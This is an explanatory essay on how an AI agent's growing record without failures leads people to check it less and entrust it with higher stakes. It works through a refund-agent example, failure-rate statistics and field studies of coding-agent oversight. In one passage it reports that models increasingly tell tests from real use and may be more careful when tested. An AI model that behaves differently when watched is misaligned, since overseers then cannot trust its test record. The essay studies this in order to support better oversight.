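# How the interval between model failures shapes the stakes people entrust to models

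## Why longer gaps between failures lead to higher stakes

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages, changing records or paying out money. People decide which actions the agent may take without asking, and how often to check its work, largely based on how often they have seen it fail. As the agent improves, they see fewer failures, so they tend to check less and give it work in which a mistake would do more harm. The next failure may take longer to happen, but fewer people are looking for it and it can do more damage.

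People can raise the stakes without being careless, because it is sensible to give more work to a system that fails less, up to a calculable point. But it is hard to tell whether a supervisor's trust matches the agent's real failure rate or the supervisor has just stopped seeing the failures.

### Terms, and a refund agent as the running example

Suppose a retailer uses an agent to decide 1,000 customer refund claims a day. A *failure* is a case in which the agent's decision violates the task's requirements, whether or not anyone notices. For example, the agent might pay a claim that the retailer's policy excludes or refuse a valid one. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a single case is a failure. At first p is 1 in 1,000, so the agent makes about one wrong decision a day. After some months and several model updates, p is 1 in 10,000, or about one wrong decision every ten days.

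A failure becomes a *visible failure* when someone notices it through review, testing, a complaint or the damage it causes. Until then it is a *silent failure*. Overpayments are more likely to stay silent than wrongful refusals, because customers whom the agent wrongly refuses often complain, while those who receive too much mostly keep quiet. The *failure interval* is the time, or the number of cases, between failures. The true interval is measured between all failures, and the observed interval only between visible ones.

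| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Review fraction, f | The share of cases that someone checks |
| Catch rate, d | The probability that a check notices a failure that is present |
| Stakes, L | The loss if a given case fails |
| Delegated authority | The set of actions a model may take without a person approving each one |
| Clean record | A run of cases with no visible failure |
| Complacency | Monitoring a system less than its risk warrants because it has been reliable |
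| Prevalence effect | The tendency of people searching for a target to miss it more often when targets are rare |
| Reliability growth model | A statistical model of how the failure rate falls as people use a system and fix its faults |
| Seeded error | A known error that someone places among real cases to measure or maintain the catch rate |
| Baseline check | A check that goes ahead however good the record is |
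| Triggered check | A check that follows a failure, an alarm or a change |

### How the loop runs

Suppose reviewers at first check all 1,000 of a retailer's daily refunds before any money goes out. They catch nine failures in ten, and each failed case costs the retailer $50. They find a failure nearly every day. When the failure rate p falls to 1 in 10,000, they find one about every eleven days and read about 11,000 cases for each failure they catch.

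The managers see those figures and cut the reviews to 50 refunds a day. The remaining reviewers rarely see a wrong decision, so their attention slips and they catch only half of the failures they review. (The catch rates are illustrative, and the calculations leave out complaints.) The rate of visible failures, p × f × d, is now 1 in 400,000 cases, or one every 400 days. The agent actually fails about 40 times in that period.

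The managers used to see the agent fail daily and now see it fail about once a year. The observed interval between failures has grown 360-fold. A factor of ten comes from the agent's improvement, and the other factor of 36 comes from fewer and worse checks. Because the record looks nearly clean, the managers let the agent settle larger claims, in which a mistake costs $500. If the next few failures also go unnoticed, the record will still look clean when somebody proposes raising the limit again.

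In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that operators in process plants and on flight decks will not monitor an automatic system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long period. Their manual skill and knowledge of the process also fade without use, yet they usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than average. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her paper is a short argument that relies on other people's vigilance studies. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, extends her argument to AI agents and argues that long use of such systems erodes the abilities people need to oversee them.

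### How much a lower failure rate justifies

The expected loss per case is the failure rate p times the stakes L. With p at 1 in 1,000 and stakes of $50, the expected loss is five cents. With p at 1 in 10,000 and stakes of $500, it is still five cents. A tenfold fall in the failure rate therefore justifies tenfold stakes, in the sense that the retailer loses no more on average than before, so higher stakes alone are not a sign of complacency.

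The benchmark depends on two conditions: someone must actually know p, and checks must go on catching failures as they did before. If reviewers can stop a bad refund before the money goes out, the expected loss per case is p × (1 − f × d) × L, and the refund example gives these figures:

| Situation | p | f | d | L | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent, full review | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 0.9 | $50 | $5.00 |
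| Better agent, full review, higher stakes | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.9 | $500 | $5.00 |
| Better agent, light review, same stakes | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.5 | $50 | $4.88 |
| Better agent, light review, higher stakes | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.5 | $500 | $48.75 |

The improvement can offset the added risk of lighter review or of higher stakes, but not both. A retailer that adopts both loses almost ten times as much per day as it did with the worse agent. The saving in reviewers' wages might still make that worthwhile, but somebody has to compare it with the added losses, and the loop continues most easily when nobody does.

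The failure rate p is hard to estimate. The retailer measured it on $50 claims, but $500 claims may involve different products and more determined fraud. Using a single p also assumes that failures are independent. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) instead presents a mathematical model in which an agent's wrong output contaminates the information it uses next, making further incidents more likely. A refund agent that misfiles a customer's history could then misjudge that customer's later claims, and a failure rate averaged over months with few failures would be too low for the days after the first mistake. Using expected loss also means counting one $500 loss the same as ten $50 losses, so a firm that a single large loss could ruin needs a stricter rule.

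### What users of coding agents have done

Most of the field evidence concerns coding agents, which people use heavily and whose makers log the sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model used each transcript to classify the session as one of nine kinds of work, and the researchers compared its labels with automatic logs, such as whether any code had changed. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The average session's value, estimated from what each task would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose 27%.

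Neither figure directly measures a fall in p or a rise in L. Fixing broken code is a type of task, and much of the broken code may be the users' own. The share of sessions spent fixing code would also shrink if other uses grew, and writing and data analysis did grow, from about 10% of sessions to 20%. The price of a task can also differ from the loss if it goes wrong, since a cheap configuration change can take down a website. Two other results still make the loop's first steps more plausible. Success rates in sessions that produced code rose over the seven months. The estimated value also rose within most kinds of work, by about 43% for building new software and 32% for fixing it, so the changing mix of tasks cannot explain the whole increase.

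Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch the requests off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them ran about 20% of sessions on full auto-approval, while those with 750 ran more than 40% that way. Experienced users also stopped the agent while it was working more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% among users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.) On Anthropic's general programming interface, where other companies build their own agents, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. The stakes in that traffic still looked modest, with 0.8% of actions irreversible by a model's estimate.

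Interviews show more clearly how trust grows from one task to the next. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. One engineer compared the process to using Google Maps at first only for unknown routes, then for partly familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. In 200,000 internal transcripts from February and August 2025, average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The average length of the longest run of actions without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Even so, more than half of those surveyed said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

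The pattern extends beyond one company's customers. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for OpenAI, studied use of the company's agent Codex in *The Shift to Agentic AI*. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. *SWE-chat*, by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues at Stanford (2026), collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to public logging. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

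All of these are correlations, because no researcher varied an agent's failure rate and watched what users did next. Models improved, products changed and new users arrived during the same months; the number of active Codex users alone grew more than fivefold. The comparison by experience may also partly reflect who became experienced. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published in February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had opened the tool about five times a day, and such people may have been readier to delegate from the start. Some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from users changing a default they never liked. However, the longest turns grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. This favours a role for accumulated trust, since better models alone would be expected to produce a jump at each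 release.

### Justified trust or eroding oversight

Anthropic's autonomy study supports the view that users' trust is justified. Experienced users stop approving every step, let the agent run and step in when something needs correcting. Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. Its internal results are consistent with this account. From August to December 2025, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If p fell that much, intervening less would be correct by the expected-loss benchmark.

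The interruptions are weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. Only about a third of them supplied missing context or corrections; in others the agent was slow, or the user already had enough to continue alone. Users who approve each action can also object by refusing a request, but with auto-approval on, they can object mid-run only by interrupting. Interruptions could therefore rise without users becoming more vigilant. In the Stanford data, interruptions stayed roughly level over time even as agents wrote more of the code, though Baumann and colleagues tracked changes by calendar month, not by how experienced each user was.

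The other reading is that oversight is eroding. Six months after the autonomy study, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission requests and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests bypassed. The company now argued that many people were clicking through by reflex, and it cited an experiment in which most paid testers approved a planted dangerous command. It was arguing for a mode that replaces human approval with an automated check, which it made the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans that August. But careful users would also approve 97% of requests if nearly all the commands were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, which is more telling because it suggests that they still judge its work when the question seems worth their time.

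In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their agents and how often they approved actions without close review. Developers who gave more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often, in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action tested. They did not compensate by using more safeguards, since none of 110 comparisons linked greater autonomy to safeguard use. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from a volunteer sample, and the correlations are modest. But under the benchmark, the people with the highest stakes would check most carefully, and in this sample they did not.

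Specialists mostly expect people to become less vigilant as failures become rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people overseeing an AI system often trust it more than is warranted. According to a comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, users "lose their sense of suspicion over time" because the systems are almost always right, and come to trust them with everything.

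Both readings can be true of the same person. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, Wu and colleagues found that 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The evidence that delegation grows with experience seems fairly strong, at least for coding. It is much less clear from field data whether people catch a smaller share of failures as they delegate more, because usage logs seldom show what users missed. Measuring that requires checking accepted work for remaining failures, as the refund managers could do with a random sample of unreviewed refunds.

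The closest evidence in the coding data comes from an automatic scan for security flaws that Baumann and colleagues ran on the code developers had kept. The scan found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines where the agent had written nearly all the code, 0.15 where the person and agent had shared the writing, and 0.12 where the person had written everything. The projects and tasks differed between those groups, so the scan cannot show whether the agent wrote worse code or developers read it less carefully. In all three groups, the flaws got past whatever review the developers gave the code before committing it.

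## Estimating the failure rate from the record

A retailer that wants to weigh p against the stakes usually has only a log of the failures somebody noticed. To estimate p from the log, the retailer has to correct for the failures that checks missed and be careful about what it infers from a period with no apparent failures.

### What to count

People can count failures per hour, per case or per opportunity to fail. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) matches the unit to the system's job. It uses failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and failures per demand for one that acts only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. For flight-control software, which is most likely to fail dangerously at take-off and landing, it suggests a rate per flight.

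Failures per case is the natural unit for the refund agent, but it can obscure which cases carry the risk. Suppose the policy excludes 20 of the 1,000 daily claims, and the agent's only mistake is to pay one excluded claim every ten days. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 per case and 1 in 200 per excluded claim. At that rate, a fraudster who sends only excluded claims would be paid on average once every 200 claims.

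A case also needs a defined beginning and end. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Xingyu Zhao, 2026) discusses a billing dispute that runs over several messages. The assessor has to decide in advance whether handing the customer to a person counts as a failure, and how to classify a conversation the customer abandons.

The log should contain the agent's own outputs. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) recommends recording each output before any other component acts on it, because those components also affect the final outcome. If a payment filter blocks the agent's worst refunds, a log of completed payments makes the agent look better than it is. The surrounding software can also add failures. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) scanned 58 failed runs of one agent system. In 26 of them, a content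 filter had crashed the run and the software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### True and observed intervals

Since visible failures occur at the rate p × f × d, the observed interval is the true interval divided by f × d, or simply by d when reviewers read every claim. Suppose they do, and let p fall tenfold while the catch rate falls from 0.5 to 0.1:

| | p | d | True interval | Observed interval |
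|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 day | 2 days |
| After | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 days | 100 days |

The agent has become ten times more reliable, but its logged failure rate has fallen fiftyfold. The log gives only the product p × d, now 1 in 100,000. A manager who overlooks the prevalence effect and assumes that reviewers still catch half the failures would estimate p at 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the true rate.

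Errors in long agent runs can go unnoticed for much of the run. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but a deviation was flagged in only 31%. All these runs were known failures, so the figures do not measure a human reviewer's catch rate. They do suggest that a reviewer who reads only the last few steps will often miss the original error.

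### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Two people who read the same refunds without conferring can estimate how many failures they both missed. Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 20,000 refunds. Ana finds 12 failures, Ben finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Ana caught 6 of Ben's 10, which suggests that she catches about 60% of all failures. If her 12 are 60% of the total, the total is 20. Together they found 16 different failures, so they missed about four, and the failure rate p is about 1 in 1,000.

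If N failures are present and two reviewers independently find each one with probabilities d₁ and d₂, the expected counts are N × d₁ for the first reviewer, N × d₂ for the second and N × d₁ × d₂ for failures found by both. Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third gives N. Ecologists use the same calculation to count animals by catching, marking and recatching them. Duran and Wiorkowski proposed it for software errors in a 1981 paper, which the National Research Council cites in *Reliability Growth* (2015).

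When the overlap is small, a difference of a few shared failures changes the estimate a lot. With 4 shared failures the estimate would have been 30, and with 8 it would have been 15. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the same 20,000 refunds would contain about two failures, and the overlap might well be zero. The reviewers would then have to read ten times as many claims, or the retailer would have to measure the catch rate with deliberately planted errors.

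Independence is the weaker assumption. If some failures are hard for everyone to see, both reviewers will find the easy ones, and the large overlap between their findings will make the record look nearly complete. If there were twenty more overpayments backed by convincing forged receipts, the estimate would stay at 20 when the true number was 40. Littlewood and Strigini described the same problem with programs that separate teams write for the same task, which tend to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder than others. Two copies of one language model would probably miss the same failures more often than two people would. As Xingyu Zhao notes, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share. The two-reviewer estimate is therefore best read as a minimum for the number of failures.

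### The rule of three

Often the record contains no visible failures. If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, and reviewers catch every failure, the chance of a clean record over n cases is (1 − p)^n. A conventional upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would occur one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

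*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. The formula works for n above about 30. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that readers of a "no events" result should ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If checks catch a share d of failures, the chance that a checked case reveals a failure is p × d, and the bound on p becomes 3/(nd), where n counts only the checked cases.

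This correction changes what the refund managers can conclude from their clean month. If reviewers read all 30,000 claims and missed nothing, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If they read 50 a day and caught half the failures, n is 1,500 and the bound is 1 in 250. The original agent, which failed once a day, would have had a 47% chance of showing no failures under that lighter review, so a clean month would be little evidence that the agent has improved.

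The bound also holds only if managers count from the start of the record. If they count from the day after the last failure, they leave that failure out. With one visible failure in the whole record, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/(nd), and with two, to about 6.3/(nd).

### An even chance of another clean run

Managers usually want to know how long the clean record will last. Bayesian statistics answers this by starting with a probability distribution for p, the prior, and updating it on the record. Take a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and assume that checks catch everything. After n clean cases, the updated density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. The chance that the next m cases are clean as well is the average of (1 − p)^m over that density:

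∫ (1 − p)^m × (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

After n days without failure, the chance of another n clean days is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. Thirty clean days therefore give a roughly even chance of another thirty. The chance of a failure in the next three days is about 9%, and the chance of 270 further clean days is about 10%. For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Strigini likewise derived a one-half chance of another t hours without failure after the first t.

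Missed failures lower the chance that the next n cases will contain no failures, visible or silent. If reviewers catch a fraction d of failures, that chance is about d/(1 + d) for large n. It is one in three when reviewers catch half the failures, and one in eleven when they catch a tenth.

The uniform prior is a strange choice for a refund agent because it assigns a 50% probability to the agent getting most claims wrong. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argued that analysts should use what they already know, and showed how much the choice of prior matters when a record contains no events. In their example, 167 patients receive a new contrast dye for X-rays without a serious reaction, while the old dye caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8% on the new dye's risk, twelve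 times the old dye's risk. A prior centred on the old dye's risk gives an average estimate of 0.022% and a 95% upper bound of 0.11%.

The retailer could do the same by starting from the previous version's rate of 1 in 1,000 and giving it the weight of 1,000 past cases. The month of light review then counts as about 750 fully checked cases, so the average estimate falls only to 1 in 1,750. If the reviewers had read every case and missed nothing, it would have fallen to 1 in 31,000.

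Littlewood and Strigini were warier of priors. They considered an engineer who has seen 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that permits this conclusion, the engineer must have given the system a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began, so the test raised the probability by only about four percentage points. The same could easily happen with a new AI model whose users expect it to be excellent, because they could put that expectation into the calculation as a prior and then mistake the result for a finding.

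Which summary of p to use depends on the decision. Calculating expected loss requires the average estimate, since the 3/n bound would overstate the loss. A pessimistic bound can also lead people to discount a correct warning. Winkler and colleagues began their work after one member's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, following about 13,000 correct negatives. Using 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while their own considered estimate gave 5.3%. Similarly, if a retailer assumes the worst about an automatic monitor that has never raised a false alarm, the monitor's first real alarm becomes easier to dismiss.

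### Reliability growth models

The calculations so far treat p as fixed. When engineers correct a fault after each failure, p should fall, and a reliability growth model estimates how fast. According to the National Research Council, reliability growth modeling began with J. T. Duane's 1964 study of aircraft accessories in development. Duane found that the cumulative failure rate fell along a straight line when plotted against total test time on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a statistical model, as ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains.

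NIST's *NHPP power law*, part of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, gives the expected number of failures by time t as a × t^b, with b between 0 and 1. The current failure rate is the derivative, a × b × t^(b − 1), so the average time between failures grows in proportion to t^β, where β = 1 − b is the *growth slope*. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* puts typical industrial growth slopes between 0.3 and 0.6.

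In NIST's worked example, a system fails eight times in a 1,500-hour test, first at 33 hours and last at 1,499. Dividing 1,500 by 8 gives an average of 187 hours between failures, but that counts the poor early performance in full. The fitted slope is 0.437, so the interval at the end of the test is 1,500/(8 × (1 − 0.437)), or 333 hours. Extrapolating the curve to 3,000 hours predicts about four more failures. Doubling the interval to 666 hours takes 2^(1/0.437), or 4.9, times the accumulated test time, about 7,300 hours in total. Increasing it tenfold takes 194 times the accumulated test time, or 33 years.

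The same arithmetic can help check claims about AI agents. At typical growth-curve slopes, cutting p tenfold by correcting failures as they appear takes between 46 and about 2,150 times the accumulated use. If the refund agent improved tenfold in a few months, most of the gain must have come from new models. In that case, a growth curve fitted to old failures is little help in predicting the next model's failure rate.

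Power-law extrapolation can also be too optimistic. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, re-examined 56 failures that Crow had used as an illustration. The failure rate dropped quickly at first and then stayed constant for most of the test, so a curve that keeps falling would predict further improvement after the actual improvement had stopped.

Software engineers have developed other models, which differ mainly in what they assume about faults and repairs:

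| Model | Assumption | Failure rate over time |
|---|---|---|
| Duane and Crow | Improvement follows accumulated use, with no fixed stock of faults | Falls as a power of time and never reaches zero |
| Jelinski-Moranda | A fixed number of equally troublesome faults, and every repair works | Drops by the same amount at each repair, eventually to zero |
| Goel-Okumoto | A finite expected number of faults, which testing reveals in proportion to how many remain | Decays exponentially |
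| Littlewood-Verrall | Repairs vary in quality, so the rate after each one is partly random | Falls on average, but can rise after a bad repair |

The assumptions of the Littlewood-Verrall model look closest to how AI models behave, since a change to a prompt or to training data can fix one behaviour and damage another. But realistic assumptions do not guarantee good predictions. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) compared several reliability models on releases from the computer maker Tandem, and the simple exponential one did best. Littlewood and Strigini recommended fitting many models to the same record and trusting whichever had predicted its later failures well. This requires a fair number of failures, and a reliable agent produces too few.

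### Faults that almost never show themselves

Reliability growth slows during testing because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system under test, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units of running time after 40 failures to 1,054 after 130. This was a 3.6-fold increase, while total running time grew almost twelvefold.

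The best-known data on rare faults come from Edward Adams, who traced the failure reports for nine large IBM software products. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints his figures. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear at a single installation about once in 5,000 years. The proportions were nearly the same for all nine products. Faults that appeared at most once in roughly 1,580 years accounted for 61.6% of the repairs but 2.9% of the failures that a typical user would see. Faults that appeared at least once in about five years accounted for 1.4% of the repairs but 53.7% of the failures.

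A count of bugs fixed is therefore a poor guide to p, and Jelinski and Moranda's assumption that all faults are equally troublesome looks badly wrong. The figures also support testing with cases drawn at random from real use, as Cobb and Mills argued, though they were promoting a development method built on such testing. What the supervisor of an AI model can learn from a failure record also depends on how many customers it covers. A fault that one customer encounters once in 5,000 years will appear about once a year among 5,000 similar customers. A provider that pools their reports can learn about failures that no single customer is likely to anticipate.

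### The limits of testing

The rule of three shows how quickly proof by testing becomes impractical. If reviewers catch half the failures, the refund managers would need these clean runs to support each bound on p:

| Bound on p | Clean cases needed | Reading 1,000 a day | Reading 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 6 days | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60,000 | 2 months | 3.3 years |
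| 1 in 100,000 | 600,000 | 1.6 years | 33 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 million | 16 years | 330 years |

The agent must also be much better than the bound to have a good chance of passing. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5% chance of completing the two-month test without a visible failure. An agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 43,000 to have an even chance.

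Life-critical systems need far lower rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. On average, one copy of such a system would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce a failure. To see whether growth models could shorten the wait, they fitted a curve to the first few faults in each of six experimental programs and extrapolated to the required rate. Finding the last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. For a slower system that testers could run at a thousand times its normal speed, it would still take 19 to 66 years.

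Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion and looked for other evidence that might help, such as a developer's past successes, formal proofs and gradual improvement of a trusted design. Each helped a little, but no combination was nearly enough. Littlewood and Strigini pointed to a different approach in the British nuclear industry, where guidelines required designers never to assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. The rest of the plant then had to be safe even if the software failed with that probability.

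Most work delegated to AI does not need to be as reliable as aviation, and a retailer can show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 by reviewing every case for a couple of months. Showing that the AI is reliable enough becomes difficult again when it may also take actions with stakes thousands of times higher, because the tolerable failure rate p is then thousands of times lower and the record needed to show it is thousands of times longer.

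### Where AI models break the assumptions

All these methods assume that future cases resemble past ones. Xingyu Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If nine-tenths of a user's questions were like the first set and the rest like the second, it would succeed about 87% of the time. With the opposite mix, it would succeed about 59% of the time. For the same reason, the refund agent's clean record on $50 claims is weak evidence about $500 claims. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a program's reliability in one setting into a figure for another, and Xingyu Zhao treats the problem as open for language models.

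Reviewers create a similar distortion when they sensibly read risky claims more often than ordinary ones. Suppose risky claims are 5% of the traffic, and over several months reviewers find ten failures among 10,000 risky claims and one among 10,000 ordinary claims. The raw failure rate is about 1 in 1,800, but weighting each group by its share of the traffic gives about 1 in 6,900, before any correction for missed failures.

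Retraining changes the system under test. A software repair usually alters a few lines, but a new version of a model can behave differently on any task. Even for ordinary software, Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do. How much of the old record still counts after a model update is a separate question. It is also harder to confirm that a repair has worked on a model than on ordinary software. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes tasks that the same model completes on some runs and fails on others, because its output is partly random. If a model mishandles a refund claim on one run in five, a single successful rerun after the repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked, since the rerun would have succeeded 80% of the time anyway. Ruling out a one-in-five failure rate with 95% confidence takes 14 successful reruns in a row.

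Failures also come in clusters. An agent that misreads a new returns policy will misjudge every claim the policy covers until somebody corrects it. If failures arrive in bursts of ten, the same failure rate p produces a tenth as many separate events, so long clean stretches are much more common. A clean run of n cases then supports an upper bound on p of about 30/n instead of 3/n. Failures also cluster within a single task. In *Capable but Unreliable*, one step off the usual successful path made the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too.

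A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. The International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. If an agent is more careful when a case looks like a test, a clean test record bounds only its failure rate on tests, and a longer test does not fix this. The retailer would do better to estimate p from real claims that it selects for review only after the agent has decided them.

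### Failure rates within long tasks

For an agent that works for hours on one task, p depends on the task's length. Researchers describe this dependence with the *hazard rate*, the chance that the agent fails in the next stretch of work if it has not failed yet. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured each model's 50% time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that the hazard rate is constant, which would make this horizon a half-life.

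If the hazard is constant, an agent can be highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its half-life. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would be 80% reliable on tasks of about three hours, and 99.9% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, a steeper drop than Ord's model predicts, and could not measure 95% horizons with confidence. Later analyses by Ord and by Fergus Hamilton fitted curves in which the hazard falls as a task goes on. With a shape parameter of 0.7, within the range Hamilton reported for leading models, the 99.9% horizon shrinks from 52 seconds to about three. Both curves pass through the same 50% point, so success rates near 50% are very weak evidence of the reliability that matters for delegation.

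The average hazard can fall over time even if the agent isn't becoming safer as it works, because the riskier tasks tend to fail first. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half have a constant hazard of 1 per hour. The average hazard starts at 0.55. After three hours, most of the high-hazard tasks have failed, and the average over the surviving tasks is 0.16, though no individual task has become less risky. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proved that the usual horizon curves cannot distinguish this effect from a real decline.

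Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether differences between tasks explain the curve, because if they do, the same tasks should tend to succeed or fail each time. Ruiqi Zhao applied this idea to data from METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five strongest models suggested a rising hazard. In the newer release, the evidence for a rise was mixed, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when the analysis kept only tasks that people had timed. The apparent rise might also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

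Studies of what happens within runs lean towards a rising hazard. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a first error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 76% of short tasks but only 22% of tasks about four times as long. If every step had been equally risky, it should have completed 33% of the longer tasks. The average over all ten models fell less than the same calculation predicts, from 76% to 51% rather than to 34%, although averaging over strong and weak models raises the expected figure somewhat. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) more cautiously fit a model of step-to-step transitions to an agent's logs and test whether it matches them before using it to predict longer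 runs.

Several of the models in these studies are out of date, so their failure rates matter less than the possibility that the risk of failure rises during a run. A supervisor can check for this by logging when the first error occurs in each run and keeping separate records for short and long tasks. An agent that has made no errors on ten-minute jobs may fail at a much higher rate in the fifth hour of an uninterrupted job.

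## How people judge risk after a long run without failures

Someone who watches an agent every day will probably judge its risk mostly by what they have seen it do, rather than calculate an upper bound on p. Psychologists have compared judging risk from experience with judging it from stated probabilities, usually by asking students to choose between small gambles. When the bad outcome is rare, the two methods often lead to opposite choices.

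### Learning a risk from a description or from experience

People can learn about a risk from a description, which gives the possible outcomes and their probabilities, or from experience, by seeing the outcomes one at a time. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave the example of a childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up read that about 1 child in 14,000 will have seizures. Their doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen, so the parents and doctor may disagree about whether to vaccinate. A retailer's managers are in the parents' position when a vendor first tells them an agent's error rate, and in the doctor's position after they have watched the agent for months.

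People who choose from a description of the odds tend to act as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are. This is a central assumption of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev found that people who had to learn the odds from experience tended to act as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are. Their participants chose between two unmarked buttons hundreds of times, and each click won or lost points according to hidden odds. In one problem, the first button always paid 3 points, while the second paid 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009) reports that the 48 participants took the gamble in 63% of their choices. Only 20% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants took it when they read the odds.

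Another of Barron and Erev's problems is closer to delegated work. One button always lost participants 3 points, and the other had a 10% chance of losing them 32. The sure loss is like the steady effort of checking, and the rare large loss is like a failure that nobody stopped. Barron and Yechiam (2009) report in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* that participants chose the gamble 60% of the time, even though it lost slightly more on average, 3.2 points.

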